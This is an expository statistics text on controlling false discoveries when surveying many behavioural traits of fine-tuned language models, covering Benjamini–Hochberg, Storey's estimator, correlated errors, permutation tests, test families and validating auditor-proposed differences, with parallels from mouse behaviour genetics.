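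A developer can accidentally lose the false discovery rate guarantee by reporting only some of a trait survey's discoveries. Suppose a developer trains a model to be warmer and adds 20 descriptions of warmth to a survey of 300 other traits. All 20 shift enormously, and the training has no side effects, so the other 300 traits are null. The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the next discovery is then 21/320 × 0.05, or 0.0033, about 20 times higher than the 0.00017 that would apply if the survey contained only the 300 null traits. On average, about one null trait will pass. One false discovery among 21 is within the intended rate of about 5%, but if the developer leaves out the warmth traits and publishes the rest as side effects, every published discovery is false. *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) makes the general point that the guarantee covers only the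 full list and is lost if some discoveries are discarded afterwards. The developer can avoid the problem here by correcting the 300 possible side effects separately from the traits it meant to change.

An example in Benjamini and Hochberg's own paper shows the same weakness. They reanalysed a trial of two heart attack treatments, with 15 comparisons of deaths and complications. The p-value for mortality was 0.0095, which was above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 but below their method's threshold of 0.013 at rank 4. They concluded that the claim of lower mortality now had appropriate support. But mortality passed only because three comparisons, on allergic reactions and bleeding, had even smaller p-values. Without those three, mortality would rank first among 12 comparisons, with a threshold of 0.0042, and no result would be significant. A claim about deaths probably shouldn't depend on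 how clear the results for allergic reactions were.

Chandrahas's case study shows how far the threshold can move. He compared the published accuracies of nine language models on a knowledge test with 14,042 questions, which gave 36 pairs. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A rough calculation from the published accuracies gives all three an uncorrected p-value between 0.01 and 0.03. Since the other 33 pairs have even smaller p-values, the Benjamini–Hochberg method would report all 36 and so have the same effect as no correction. (Chandrahas had only total scores, so he could not pair the models' answers, and a paired test might have separated more of the neighbours.)

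### Estimating how many traits are null

The Benjamini–Hochberg estimate mt / R(t) treats all m traits as possible sources of false discoveries, although some of them have really shifted. Storey's method estimates the share of null traits, π₀, from the p-values themselves. Null traits have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while shifted traits mostly have small ones. Most p-values above some value λ, such as 0.5, therefore belong to null traits. Dividing their number by the share of null p-values expected above λ gives

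estimate of π₀ = (number of p-values above λ) / (m × (1 − λ)).

In the running example, about 135 of the 270 null traits will have p-values above 0.5. If the real shifts are 7 points, on average less than one of the 30 shifted traits will also have a p-value above 0.5. The estimate is then 135.5/150, or 0.90, the correct value. If the real shifts are 2.8 points, about nine shifted traits will have p-values above 0.5, and the estimate rises to 0.96. This overestimate of π₀ is conservative because it makes the correction stricter.

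A developer can use this estimate to calculate how much of the list at a fixed cut-off is probably false. At 0.05, a survey that reports 37.5 traits has an estimated FDR of 0.90 × 15/37.5, or 36%. The developer can instead run the Benjamini–Hochberg method at the level q/π₀. According to *Adaptive Storey's null proportion estimator* (2023), the estimator first appeared in a 1982 paper by Schweder and Spjøtvoll, and Storey, Taylor and Siegmund showed in 2004 that this adaptive method controls the FDR when λ is fixed in advance.

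For most trait surveys the gain is small, because a π₀ of 0.9 raises the level only from 5% to 5.6%. The estimate is also noisy. The number of null p-values above 0.5 varies between surveys with a standard deviation of about 8, so an estimate of 0.90 has a margin of about 0.11 on each side, and the data would be compatible with no shifted traits or with more than 60. *False Discovery Rate Computation* (2020) recommends setting π₀ to 1 when most of the tests are likely to be null. Storey's estimate is more useful if training has changed half of the traits, because the level then doubles.

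Researchers can also use the estimate to check a list that somebody else produced. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English. The searching models used their own judgement to decide which patterns were real. The researchers then retested every reported pattern with 100 fresh queries and applied Storey's estimate, with λ = 0.5, to the resulting p-values.

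Most of the lists were unreliable. The researchers ran two text tasks, one of them with three different searching models. On these tasks, the estimated FDR averaged 27% for an agent that kept a research log of its queries and 93% when the researchers asked the model about its own behaviour. On three image tasks, the averages for five search methods ranged from 51% to 67%. A statistical correction designed for such searches brought most of the rates down to the target of 10% or below, but the methods then found 36% fewer true patterns on average for the same number of queries.

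Some of the highest FDR estimates are probably too high. Madras and colleagues used one-sided tests, so when a model does the opposite of what a pattern predicts, the p-value is close to 1 instead of anywhere between 0 and 1. Storey's formula counts such a pattern about twice. For self-reports on the use of hedging words, the formula gave an FDR of 100%, although 19% of the patterns passed the retest at the 0.05 level. The researchers also report the share of patterns that failed the retest, which was 81% in this case. On average, the two measures mostly agree.

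### Screening many traits or claiming that one has changed

The right error rate to control depends on what the developer will do with the list. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the false discovery rate in screening, such as testing many chemicals as possible drugs, because too many false leads would waste effort at the confirmation stage.

A developer who will retest every reported trait can be more lenient still. In the example with 7-point shifts, the uncorrected 0.05 threshold produces 24 true and 13.5 false discoveries. Retesting these with 100 fresh prompts, again at 0.05, leaves about 19 true and 0.7 false discoveries. Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg method to the original survey leaves about 12 true and 0.5 false. If the developer publishes the list without a retest, a reasonable minimum is to control the FDR and state the level used and the number of traits surveyed.

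Controlling the family-wise error rate is better when each reported shift has to be reliable individually. If a developer wrongly announces that training made a model more willing to encourage self-harm, the error matters even if 95% of the other reported shifts are correct. Holm's method limits the probability of making even one false claim. It would find only about five of the 30 shifts in the running example, so a developer who expects to make claims about individual traits needs more data on those traits.

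A developer who wrote down before the survey that flattery was the one trait of interest can test it at 0.05 without correction, and the observed 6-point shift (p = 0.016) is significant. The same p-value is weak evidence if the developer singled out flattery only because it was near the top of 300 results.

### An early parallel in mouse behaviour

Behaviour geneticists had this problem long before anyone surveyed language models. They compare inbred strains of mice on many measures, such as how far the animals walk and where they pause in an open arena. Benjamini, Drai and colleagues (2001), in *Controlling the false discovery rate in behavior genetics research*, wrote that screening so many measures for any significant difference raises the multiple comparisons problem "in its most severe form". They noted that the Bonferroni correction reduced power so much that many researchers made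 no correction at all. As a compromise, they proposed controlling the false discovery rate (FDR), and they tested two ways of doing so on a study of exploratory behaviour and another that compared strains in different laboratories. Both methods found more differences than the traditional corrections did.

In the parallel with trait surveys, mouse strains correspond to models and behavioural measures to traits. Researchers in both fields want to know which of many differences are real without having predicted them. Later mouse studies were similar in size to large trait surveys. *High-throughput behavioral phenotyping in the expanded panel of BXD recombinant inbred strains* found sex differences on 97 of 257 measures, with about five expected to be false. The researchers controlled the FDR, although the paper mistakenly says they controlled the family-wise error rate at 0.05. With five false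 discoveries expected, the probability of at least one is close to 100%.

Researchers studying mice that lack the gene *Lgals3* combined the two kinds of correction. They screened 665 outcomes with an FDR analysis, then applied a Bonferroni correction to the significant behaviours. It is sensible to apply a stricter standard to the claims that matter, but the second step apparently used the same animals, so it does not provide independent confirmation. Similarly, if a language model's trait looks shifted because of an unlucky set of prompts, it will look shifted again when the developer retests it on the same responses.

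*Big behavior*, a review of automated methods for measuring animal behaviour, reports that researchers most often ignore multiple testing, although five independent tests are enough to raise the risk of a false alarm to 23%. Correcting for multiple tests within a single laboratory also cannot reveal differences between laboratories. *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* compared two strains on a maze in six laboratories and found that the strain difference on one measure differed in direction between Giessen and Munich. *Replicability issues in the analysis of open field behavior* (2002) therefore combined FDR control with data from three laboratories and a statistical model suited to such data. In a trait survey, repeated training runs serve a similar purpose to multiple laboratories.

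### Surveying a model against itself

A developer can test part of the survey's procedure by comparing the original model with itself. The model answers all the prompts again, the judge scores the new responses, and the developer analyses the two sets of scores as if they came from different models. Because the model is the same, no trait has a true difference, so about 15 of the 300 should pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg method at q = 0.05 should report no differences in about 95% of such comparisons. Visible differences in scores are still to be expected because, according to Chandrahas, two evaluations of a model that samples its responses at random can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

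If 40 traits pass instead of 15, something is wrong. The judge may have become stricter between the two sessions, the test may handle skewed scores badly, or the second set of responses may have used a different temperature or system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation). If almost none pass, the software may have reused stored responses instead of collecting new ones.

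The average of the 300 shifts is also worth checking. If the judge scores everything 1 point higher in the second session, the expected number of false alarms rises only from 15 to about 24, which could be due to chance. But the average of 300 independent shifts has a standard error of only about 0.1 points, so an average of 1 point is far too large to be due to chance.

The check measures response noise and judge noise, but not variation between prompts. When a model is compared with itself, the true difference on every prompt is zero, so the variance ω² from the running example disappears. The standard error is then 2.0 points instead of 2.5, as it is with a fixed list of prompts. A developer who used the spread of the shifts in this check to set the threshold for the fine-tuned model would report every trait that moved by more than 3.9 points, including about 32 null traits instead of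 13.5.

For the same reason, the check cannot detect that many prompts are variants of one scenario. A self-comparison has no training effect for the variants to share. The check also cannot detect the error of treating several responses to one prompt as independent. It misses any judge bias that depends on something training changed, such as response length, because both sets of responses come from the same model. It also does not measure variation between training runs, for which the developer needs a retrained control model.

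A permutation check can help estimate the number of false discoveries without new responses. In *Novel Candidate Genes Associated with Hippocampal Oscillations*, researchers looked for correlations between brain activity and 351 behavioural traits across mouse strains. They randomly reassigned the brain measurements among the strains a thousand times and used the correlations that still passed their threshold to estimate how many of their discoveries were false. In a trait survey, the developer can randomly swap the labels "old model" and "new model" on each prompt. This removes any consistent shift between the models but keeps the size of every paired difference, including the part that comes from the choice of prompts. If a scenario has several variants, swapping their labels together also preserves the similarity between them. The number of traits that pass after each round of swaps then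 shows how many false discoveries to expect from the prompts, responses and judge together.

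## Correlated traits and which tests to correct together

Most of the false-discovery counts so far are based on the assumption that the errors in different traits' measured shifts are unrelated. In a real survey, many traits rise and fall together, so the developer has to know how far a correction still holds and which tests it should cover.

### Why traits move together

Some traits overlap in meaning, so a survey that lists both flattery and obsequiousness measures nearly the same thing twice. Fedorinina and colleagues deliberately included several questionnaires on the same subject. Across their 22 models, the rank correlations between anxiety scales from different questionnaires ranged from 0.44 to 0.76. For depression scales they ranged from 0.34 to 0.63, and only one of these correlations was significant, so scales that share a name may not measure the same thing.

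A general change in behaviour can also move many scores. If training makes responses longer, they have more room for compliments, caveats and warnings. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, describe a more drastic case. They trained small models on true-or-false questions, using a reward computed from the model's own answers, and one version of the reward made the model always give the same answer, so it could not change its answer to please a user. As a result, with one of the two prompts, its sycophancy score fell by 24 points, which counted as a significant improvement, while its accuracy fell by 25 points.

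Correlation can also come from the design of the survey. In the running example, each trait has its own 100 prompts. If a developer instead saves money by scoring each response on all 300 traits, one unusually gushing response raises the scores for flattery, warmth and optimism together. A judge that becomes stricter between two sessions affects the scores for every trait it assesses. A single training run that happens to produce a friendly model shifts all the traits related to friendliness.

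### Real shared change and shared error

If training made the model friendlier and 40 traits rose as a result, all 40 are true discoveries, though they are better thought of as one change. This kind of correlation does not invalidate a correction. The correlation that matters for false discoveries is between the errors, meaning the differences between the measured and true shifts.

When a chance event in a training run shifts several traits together, the shift is a real change in the resulting model, but it is a shared error in any estimate of the training procedure's effects.

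The developer can tell these cases apart by repeating different parts of the survey. Shifts caused by an unlucky set of prompts or responses will mostly disappear with fresh prompts. Shifts caused by one judge's preference for long answers will persist with fresh prompts but may disappear with a different judge. Shifts caused by the training run will persist through both checks and shrink or reverse only when the developer retrains the model.

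### False discoveries in clumps

Correlation changes how false alarms are spread over surveys but not their average number, because each null trait still has a 5% chance of passing a fixed threshold. In the extreme case where all 270 null traits have the same error, 95% of surveys have no false alarms and 5% have 270, so the average is still 13.5.

The next table shows a less extreme case, in which every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5.

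| False alarms among 270 null traits at the 0.05 threshold | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Median survey | 13 | 5 |
| Exceeded in about one survey in 10 | 18 | 35 |
| Exceeded in about one survey in 100 | 22 | 114 |

A long list of shifted traits is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If none of the 300 traits had shifted, a survey with independent errors would almost never show 40 traits below the threshold, but about one survey in ten would if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

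The Benjamini–Hochberg method does not stop false findings from occurring in clumps. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, applied it to thousands of biological datasets in which they had shuffled the group labels or simulated the data so that no real differences remained. In most of these experiments, more than 95% of datasets gave no findings, as expected at the 5% level. But in simulated and real data on DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA), the remaining datasets sometimes had false findings on up to 20% of the measurements. In datasets with about 65 metabolites, which are more strongly correlated, the share sometimes reached 85%.

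Kanduri and colleagues warn that hundreds of findings can all be false, although researchers tend to assume otherwise. This can happen in trait surveys too. If no trait had shifted and every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the Benjamini–Hochberg method at the 5% level would report more than 100 of the 300 traits in roughly three surveys in a thousand. That is rare, but a developer who got such a list could not tell from its length that the findings were false.

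### What Benjamini–Hochberg guarantees for correlated tests

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that the method still keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) at or below (m₀/m) × q under a condition called positive regression dependence. In the running example, that limit is 4.5%. Roughly, the condition is that a higher result on a null trait never makes high results on the other traits less likely. One-sided tests with normally distributed errors meet it if no null trait's error is negatively correlated with any other trait's error. The shifted traits may be related to one another in any way.

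This guarantee does not cover trait surveys because they include opposite traits. Suppose training made a model more tactful but did not change its bluntness. If its responses in a survey happen to sound blunt, measured bluntness rises and measured tact falls. A false discovery about bluntness is then most likely in surveys that miss the real rise in tact, which makes false discoveries a larger share of the list.

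Two-sided tests cause a similar problem even when all the correlations are positive. Suppose warmth has really risen, flattery has not changed, and their measurement errors are positively correlated. If chance pushes measured flattery far down, its p-value will be small, but the correlated error in warmth tends to shrink the measured rise and increase its p-value. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, explains that the usual proof fails because a two-sided test combines two tails that affect correlated results in opposite ways.

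For about twenty years statisticians believed that the method was nevertheless safe for two-sided tests with normal errors. As late as 2025, *Dependence-Aware False Discovery Rate Control in Two-Sided Gaussian Mean Testing* (2025) noted that it performed well empirically although nobody had a general proof. Dobriban disproved the conjecture with a constructed case in which 96% of the tests are null and one shared factor pushes the null and the real effects in opposite directions. At a nominal level of 1%, the FDR exceeds 1.04%. (He obtained the proof from the language model GPT-5.6 Pro and then checked it.)

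*How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) reports cases where the excess is much larger than 0.04 percentage points, which would be negligible in a trait survey. At a nominal 5%, the FDR can reach at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests. In the one-sided construction, the null effects are positively correlated with each other and negatively correlated with the real effects, much as bluntness is with tact. These cases use very many tests and carefully tuned correlations, so an ordinary survey will probably come closer to 5%. But the figures are lower bounds on the worst case, and nobody has shown that the FDR can't go higher.

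It is still unknown in general whether the worst-case FDR for normal errors grows with the number of tests. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure* (Shang and Guo, 2026) proved that it does not if correlations fade quickly enough with distance between tests in a list. That condition suits positions along a genome better than traits, since a change in response length can connect any trait with any other. The bound is also loose. At the 5% level with 10,000 tests, all null, it allows an FDR about 15 times the nominal level, whereas a result from 2001 already limits it to 9.8 times.

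### The price of a guarantee for any correlation

That older limit also comes from Benjamini and Yekutieli. They proved that under any form of dependence, the FDR is at most the usual bound multiplied by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

For 300 tests the sum is about 6.3. In the running example, the Benjamini–Hochberg method at 5% therefore guarantees an FDR of at most 28%, whatever the correlations. To bring the guarantee back to 5%, the developer can run the method at q/6.3, or 0.8%. This is called the Benjamini–Yekutieli method.

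With shifts of 7 points, the Benjamini–Yekutieli method has much less power than Benjamini–Hochberg, finding about 5 of the 30 shifted traits instead of about 12. Bonferroni also finds about 5, and it protects against even one false discovery under any correlation. The Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold is more lenient than Bonferroni's only if the survey has at least seven discoveries, so there is little reason to choose it when training has few side effects.

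The factor of 6.3 also protects against situations that developers are unlikely to meet. Benjamini and Yekutieli call the distribution that produces the worst case for an all-null set "quite bizarre, and rarely encountered in practice". Researchers seem to agree that the method is too strict. Kanduri and colleagues searched for DNA methylation studies published since 2020, and fewer than 2% of those that named one of three common corrections used this method.

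### A permutation test that keeps the traits together

Bonferroni and Holm remain valid for correlated traits, but they are stricter than necessary. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* gives the example of a comparison that includes two identical methods. The duplicate adds no information, yet Holm's correction becomes stricter because it counts one more method. The same happens when a survey measures correlated traits such as flattery and obsequiousness.

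A permutation test associated with the statisticians Westfall and Young avoids much of this loss by measuring the correlation in the data. Suppose a developer scores the same responses to four prompts on three traits and gets these paired differences:

| Prompt | Flattery | Warmth | Bluntness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | +15 | −10 |
| 2 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| 3 | +10 | +20 | −5 |
| 4 | +15 | +5 | −20 |
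| Mean | +10 | +10 | −7.5 |

If training changed nothing, the labels "old model" and "new model" are arbitrary on each prompt. Swapping them for a prompt reverses the signs of all three differences in that row. For example, swapping the labels on prompts 2 and 3 gives means of +7.5 for flattery, 0 for warmth and −7.5 for bluntness, so the largest shift in either direction is 7.5 points.

Four prompts allow 16 combinations of swaps, including no swap. In 4 of the 16, the largest shift on any trait is at least 10 points, so the corrected p-value for flattery is 4/16, or 0.25. The uncorrected p-value for flattery is also 0.25, because in this example the other two traits never shift by at least 10 points unless flattery does too. A Bonferroni correction would triple the uncorrected p-value to 0.75.

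In a real survey, the developer also divides each mean by its standard error before taking the largest value, so that noisy traits don't dominate. With 100 prompts there are too many combinations to try them all, so a computer draws perhaps 10,000 at random. The threshold for every trait is the value that the largest result exceeds in only 5% of these draws. Repeating the calculation without the traits already reported makes the test slightly more powerful, much as Holm improves on Bonferroni.

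Swapping labels separately for each trait would destroy the correlation and bring the threshold back to about the Bonferroni level. When the developer swaps whole rows, the gain depends on how strongly the errors are correlated:

| Correlation between errors on 300 traits | Smallest shift reported | Shifts of 7 points found, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 points | 5 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 points | 7 |
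| 0.8 | 7.7 points | 12 |

This test also works with 5,000 reshuffles, which cannot produce a p-value small enough for Bonferroni. Using the largest shift already corrects for multiple comparisons, so the developer compares the p-value with 0.05 instead of 0.00017.

Westfall and Young's method does not always find more differences than Holm's. Benjamini and Yekutieli cite a study, reported by Steel and Torrie, that compared the uterine weights of six groups of mice with those of a control group. Westfall and Young found three differences when they applied their method to this study, but Holm's method finds the same three when applied to the published p-values.

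The number of traits that pass the 0.05 threshold in each round of swaps also shows how strongly false alarms tend to occur together. If 40 traits pass in the actual survey, and 40 or more pass in one round out of ten, that many passes would not be unusual by chance.

Kanduri and colleagues compared corrections on about 160 simulated datasets to which they had added some real effects. The family-wise methods made the fewest false discoveries and found the fewest real effects, while Benjamini–Hochberg found the most real effects but often made many false discoveries. Benjamini–Yekutieli and a resampling method for the FDR fell in between. About 60 of the datasets were chosen because Benjamini–Hochberg had gone wrong on them, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often that happens.

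Permutation covers only errors from prompts, responses and random judge noise, not a judge's preference for longer answers or variation between training runs.

### Testing groups of traits before their members

A developer can also test groups of overlapping traits first. Geneticists do something similar when they look for variants that affect a gene's activity. They often correct for the many variants near each gene, then apply an FDR correction across genes. According to Kanduri and colleagues, an earlier evaluation found that this two-step method controlled the FDR better than a single correction across all the tests.

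Suppose the developer sorts the 300 traits into 30 groups of ten before the survey, with groups such as friendliness and caution. The developer can apply a Bonferroni correction within each group by multiplying the smallest of its ten p-values by ten to get a p-value for the group. If the smallest is 0.0004, the group's p-value is 0.004. The developer then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg method to the 30 group p-values.

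A significant result for a group shows that at least one of its traits has shifted, but not which one. The developer then tests the traits in each selected group at a stricter level, because those groups were chosen for their low p-values. If 5 of the 30 groups pass, a suitable level within each is 0.05 × 5/30, or 0.8%. The smallest p-value in a group of ten then has to be below 0.0008, compared with 0.00017 if all 300 traits were in one list and only one was significant. This works best when real shifts are concentrated in a few groups. If each of the 30 groups contains one shifted trait, the first stage eliminates few groups and grouping helps less.

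A composite score goes further by replacing the ten traits with their average. If the traits have independent errors with a standard error of 2.5 points, the average has a standard error of only 0.8. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors it is

2.5 × √((1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10) = 1.9 points.

If all ten friendliness traits rise by 7 points, the developer has a 74% chance of detecting the rise with a Bonferroni correction for 30 composites. With a correction for 300 tests, the chance of detecting it on any particular trait is 17%.

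If only flattery rises by 7 points and the other nine traits stay the same, the composite rises by 0.7 points and the developer will almost certainly miss the change. Composites are therefore better for detecting broad changes of tone, and a rare and dangerous trait needs its own test. Traits that point in opposite directions cancel out when averaged, so a composite for friendliness has to reverse the score for coldness first.

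The traits in a composite also have to be related. The anxiety scales that Fedorinina and colleagues used would make a more convincing composite than their depression scales, which correlated more weakly with each other. These correlations are indirect evidence, because they show which scores are high in the same models, and training could change the score on one scale without changing the other.

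### Which tests belong in one family

Researchers must choose which family of tests to correct together. Benjamini and Yekutieli discuss a 1979 study of low lead exposure in children, which reported 35 outcomes in three sets: teachers' ratings, intelligence scores, and verbal processing with reaction times. A family-wise correction within each set leaves six significant differences, while one across all 35 outcomes leaves two. Critics attacked the study partly for not correcting across all 35. The Benjamini–Hochberg method gives nine significant differences either way, so the choice of family doesn't change the count in this study.

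The two kinds of correction differ because adding tests can only make a family-wise threshold stricter, whereas the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold relaxes again as discoveries are added. If the FDR is controlled within each of several families, it is usually controlled in the combined list too, provided the families are large and not all of their traits are null. This fails when a survey is split into many small families. If training shifted nothing and the developer applied Benjamini–Hochberg separately to 30 independent groups of ten traits, the chance of at least one false discovery would be 79%, compared with 5% if it were applied once to all 300.

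#### One family of 166 tests

Mytsyk and colleagues put all 166 tests in their paper into one family. The tests come from 26 fine-tuning runs and cover several versions of the reward, five base models and three competing methods. The Benjamini–Hochberg method at 5% keeps the 77 results with p-values of at most 0.0228. They argue for pooling because a false discovery rate describes all of a paper's reported results together, not any one experiment. Pooling also stops researchers from defining small families around their favourite results.

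But nearly half of the tests succeeded, so the threshold is nearly half of the uncorrected 0.05. Successes by the competing methods also make it easier for the researchers' own method to pass. For example, the main comparison lists eight results for two alternative rewards, neither of which reduced sycophancy significantly. If there were no real effect in any of the eight tests and the tests were independent, the pooled threshold would produce at least one false improvement 17% of the time. Correcting the eight separately would limit that risk to 5%. A reader who cares about only one of the experiments therefore has less protection than they might expect from the 5% rate.

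Mytsyk and colleagues also justify the correction by assuming positive dependence, which is plausible for most of their tests because they compare many runs with the same original model on the same questions. If that model's measured sycophancy were too high by chance, every run would seem to improve. All the tests are one-sided, so they avoid the problem with two tails. A trait survey could not use only one-sided tests for improvement, because they can never detect a harmful change. With one of the prompts, the collapsed model's sycophancy score rose by 24 points, and no test in the family could have shown that increase to be significant.

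The family of tests also includes three scores and their average, so one real improvement can count as several discoveries and loosen the significance threshold for unrelated tests.

#### One primary hypothesis

Jittham did not correct for multiple comparisons in his study of how often six models call hotel reviews genuine when a user disputes their first answer. He argues that this was justified because he tested his primary hypothesis with a single test on all the models together, the tests of individual models were exploratory, and he reports effect sizes and confidence intervals throughout.

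The argument about the primary test is correct in principle, since one test chosen in advance needs no correction. It is weaker here because the methods section doesn't mention the pooled test and describes all comparisons as within individual models. This doesn't affect the main finding. The pooled difference, recalculated from the six models' published rates, is about 5.7 standard errors, which would remain significant after a correction for thousands of tests.

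The results for individual models depend more on the correction:

| Model | Uncorrected p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.002 | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.003 | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.012 | No | Significant | Significant |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.015 | No | Significant | Significant |
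| o3 | 0.029 | No | No | Significant |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.126 | No | No | No |

Five of the six models show a significant effect without a correction, and all five remain significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg method. A correction would have had little effect on Jittham's conclusions, unless he wanted to make a separate claim about o3.

Calling tests exploratory is reasonable as long as they are also presented that way in the conclusions. Jittham's abstract, the part most people read, states that more capable models show larger effects, but this exploratory result is based on only one of three model pairs. The rise was larger for the reasoning model in the OpenAI pair (11 points for o3, 4 for GPT-4.1) but smaller in the Anthropic and DeepSeek pairs. On average, reasoning and non-reasoning models differed by 0.3 points.

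Confidence intervals don't replace a correction either. With six independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses its true value is 26%.

#### Matching the family to the claim

Neither paper's rule is right for every survey. A developer who publishes one list of side effects needs a single family containing every trait that could have appeared on it. A single trait named in advance can have its own test. If the developer surveys ten versions of a model and announces the most striking shift in any of them, the family has 3,000 tests, but separate reports on each version could each use a family of 300. Writing down the families before scoring prevents the choice from depending on the results.

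A family of tests grows much faster when a study compares many models. With 56 traits and all 231 pairs of 22 models, the study by Fedorinina and colleagues allows 12,936 tests. If no two models differed, about 647 tests would still pass the 0.05 threshold. These false positives would also cluster, because a model's score on a trait enters 21 comparisons, and a score that is unusually high or low by chance affects them all.

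All-pairs comparisons also violate positive regression dependence. If model B scores too high by chance, the difference A − B falls while B − C rises. Benjamini and Yekutieli left open whether the Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the FDR in this setting, although simulations suggested that it does.

Most researchers don't need to compare every pair of models. Comparing each model with one reference model takes 21 × 56, or 1,176 tests. Alternatively, a researcher can first test each trait for any difference among the 22 models, then compare pairs only on the traits that pass. If ten traits pass, 2,310 pairwise tests remain, and these need the same stricter significance level as the members of a selected group.

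## Traits proposed after looking at the models' outputs

A survey of 300 traits listed in advance can only detect changes in those traits. To find others, researchers have a language model read responses from the old and new models and describe how they differ. It might propose, for example, that the new model praises the user's taste before answering. If the researchers test this hypothesis on the same responses that suggested it, the usual corrections for multiple tests no longer protect against false positives.

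### Why correcting the final list is not enough

Every correction for multiple comparisons depends on the number of tests. A developer who picks the ten most interesting of 300 traits can still correct for all 300. But when a language model writes down one difference between outputs, the number of tests is unknown, because it could have written down others instead, such as differences in length, tone or choice of examples.

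If two models are identical and each trait's measured shift has a standard error of 2.5 points, the largest of 300 independent shifts is typically about 7.6 points, and the largest of 50,000 is about 10.9. A developer who sees a single proposed trait with a shift of 9 points therefore can't tell whether that is unusually large without knowing how many candidates the trait was chosen from.

Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg method only to the written proposals corrects for too few tests. Suppose again that the models are identical, and that a language model proposes ten differences, each the most striking of 30 independent differences it could have proposed. At the 5% level, the method corrects for only ten tests and reports at least one false difference in at least 78% of such surveys.

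The wording of a proposed trait can also reflect chance patterns in the data. If several of the new model's responses happen to mention music and several others mention cooking, "draws on music and cooking" will fit those responses well, although nobody would have thought of testing it beforehand.

Researchers can avoid both problems by dividing the prompts into a construction set and a validation set. The language model reads responses only from the construction set, and the researchers test its proposals only on the validation set. The validation responses have no influence on which differences the model proposes, so the researchers have to correct only for the number of proposals they test, however many differences the model considered.

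Splitting the prompts reduces power because only 50 of the 100 are left for testing. The standard error rises from 2.5 to 3.5 points, and the power to detect a 7-point shift at the 0.05 threshold falls from 80% to 51%. A developer who has already surveyed 300 traits can avoid this loss by using all 30,000 pairs of responses to propose traits and writing new prompts to test them. With 20 proposed traits and 100 new prompts for each, the Bonferroni correction requires an observed shift of 7.6 points, compared with 9.4 for the original 300 traits.

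A validation set becomes less useful with reuse. If a proposed trait fails and the researchers reword it after looking at the results, they have used the validation responses to construct the new version, so those responses can no longer test it independently. When no difference exists, ten independent tests at the 0.05 threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result.

### A blinded test of each proposed difference

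Pope and colleagues built their auditing method around such a split. They first group related prompts into contexts. Each of the 135 Persona categories is one context. They sort BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia, into 50 contexts by similarity of meaning, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, into 15.

Within each context, all responses to a prompt go into the same set. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other, so a hypothesis fitted to some of them would probably fit the others too. GPT-5 then reads about 20 construction responses from each model and describes the difference in about 100 words.

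A second language model, the discriminator, receives this description and one validation prompt with its response. It is not told which model wrote the response. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of the old model rather than the new one. If the description is useful, responses from the old model tend to score higher.

The researchers check this with a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the scores together and compares the ranks of the two groups. Its test statistic, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the AUC. Because the test is one-sided, a description that attributes the behaviour to the wrong model fails even if it separates the two models perfectly. The researchers then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg method at 5% to all the hypotheses from one set of prompts.

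When the two models don't differ, the AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of approximately

1 / √(3N),

where N is the number of responses scored, half from each model. With 120 responses, this is 0.053.

When the discriminator is blinded, a poor one mainly misses real differences rather than reporting false ones, because no discriminator can tell apart two models that respond in exactly the same way, except by luck. Pope and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other discriminators. For one subtle intervention, which edited a few facts, the average number of validated hypotheses per set of prompts fell from 29 with the original discriminator to 14 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 17 with GPT-5 nano. Researchers therefore have to choose the discriminator before seeing the results, since picking the one that validates the most hypotheses would be another form of multiple testing.

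### Recovering 36 known personas

Pope and colleagues tested whether the method detects known differences by comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a copy instructed to answer like a particular kind of person. They used 36 personas, such as a narcissist, a Buddhist or someone who wants to become popular. For each persona, they searched for differences on prompts about the other 35 and repeated the process four times with new prompts.

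On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed validation, with a mean AUC of 0.94. The mean AUC was still 0.88 when the discriminator applied the hypotheses to other contexts. Another language model judged whether each hypothesis described the persona. For every persona, each of the four runs included at least one hypothesis that this model judged to be a match.

That criterion is lenient, because if a judge wrongly accepted 5% of hypotheses, a set of 35 independent hypotheses would contain at least one false match 83% of the time. The judge's decisions are also somewhat uncertain. On a sample of 60 hypotheses, it agreed with one human rater 83% of the time and with another 77% of the time, and the two humans agreed with each other 77% of the time. Stronger evidence is that 65% of contexts led to a hypothesis that described the persona.

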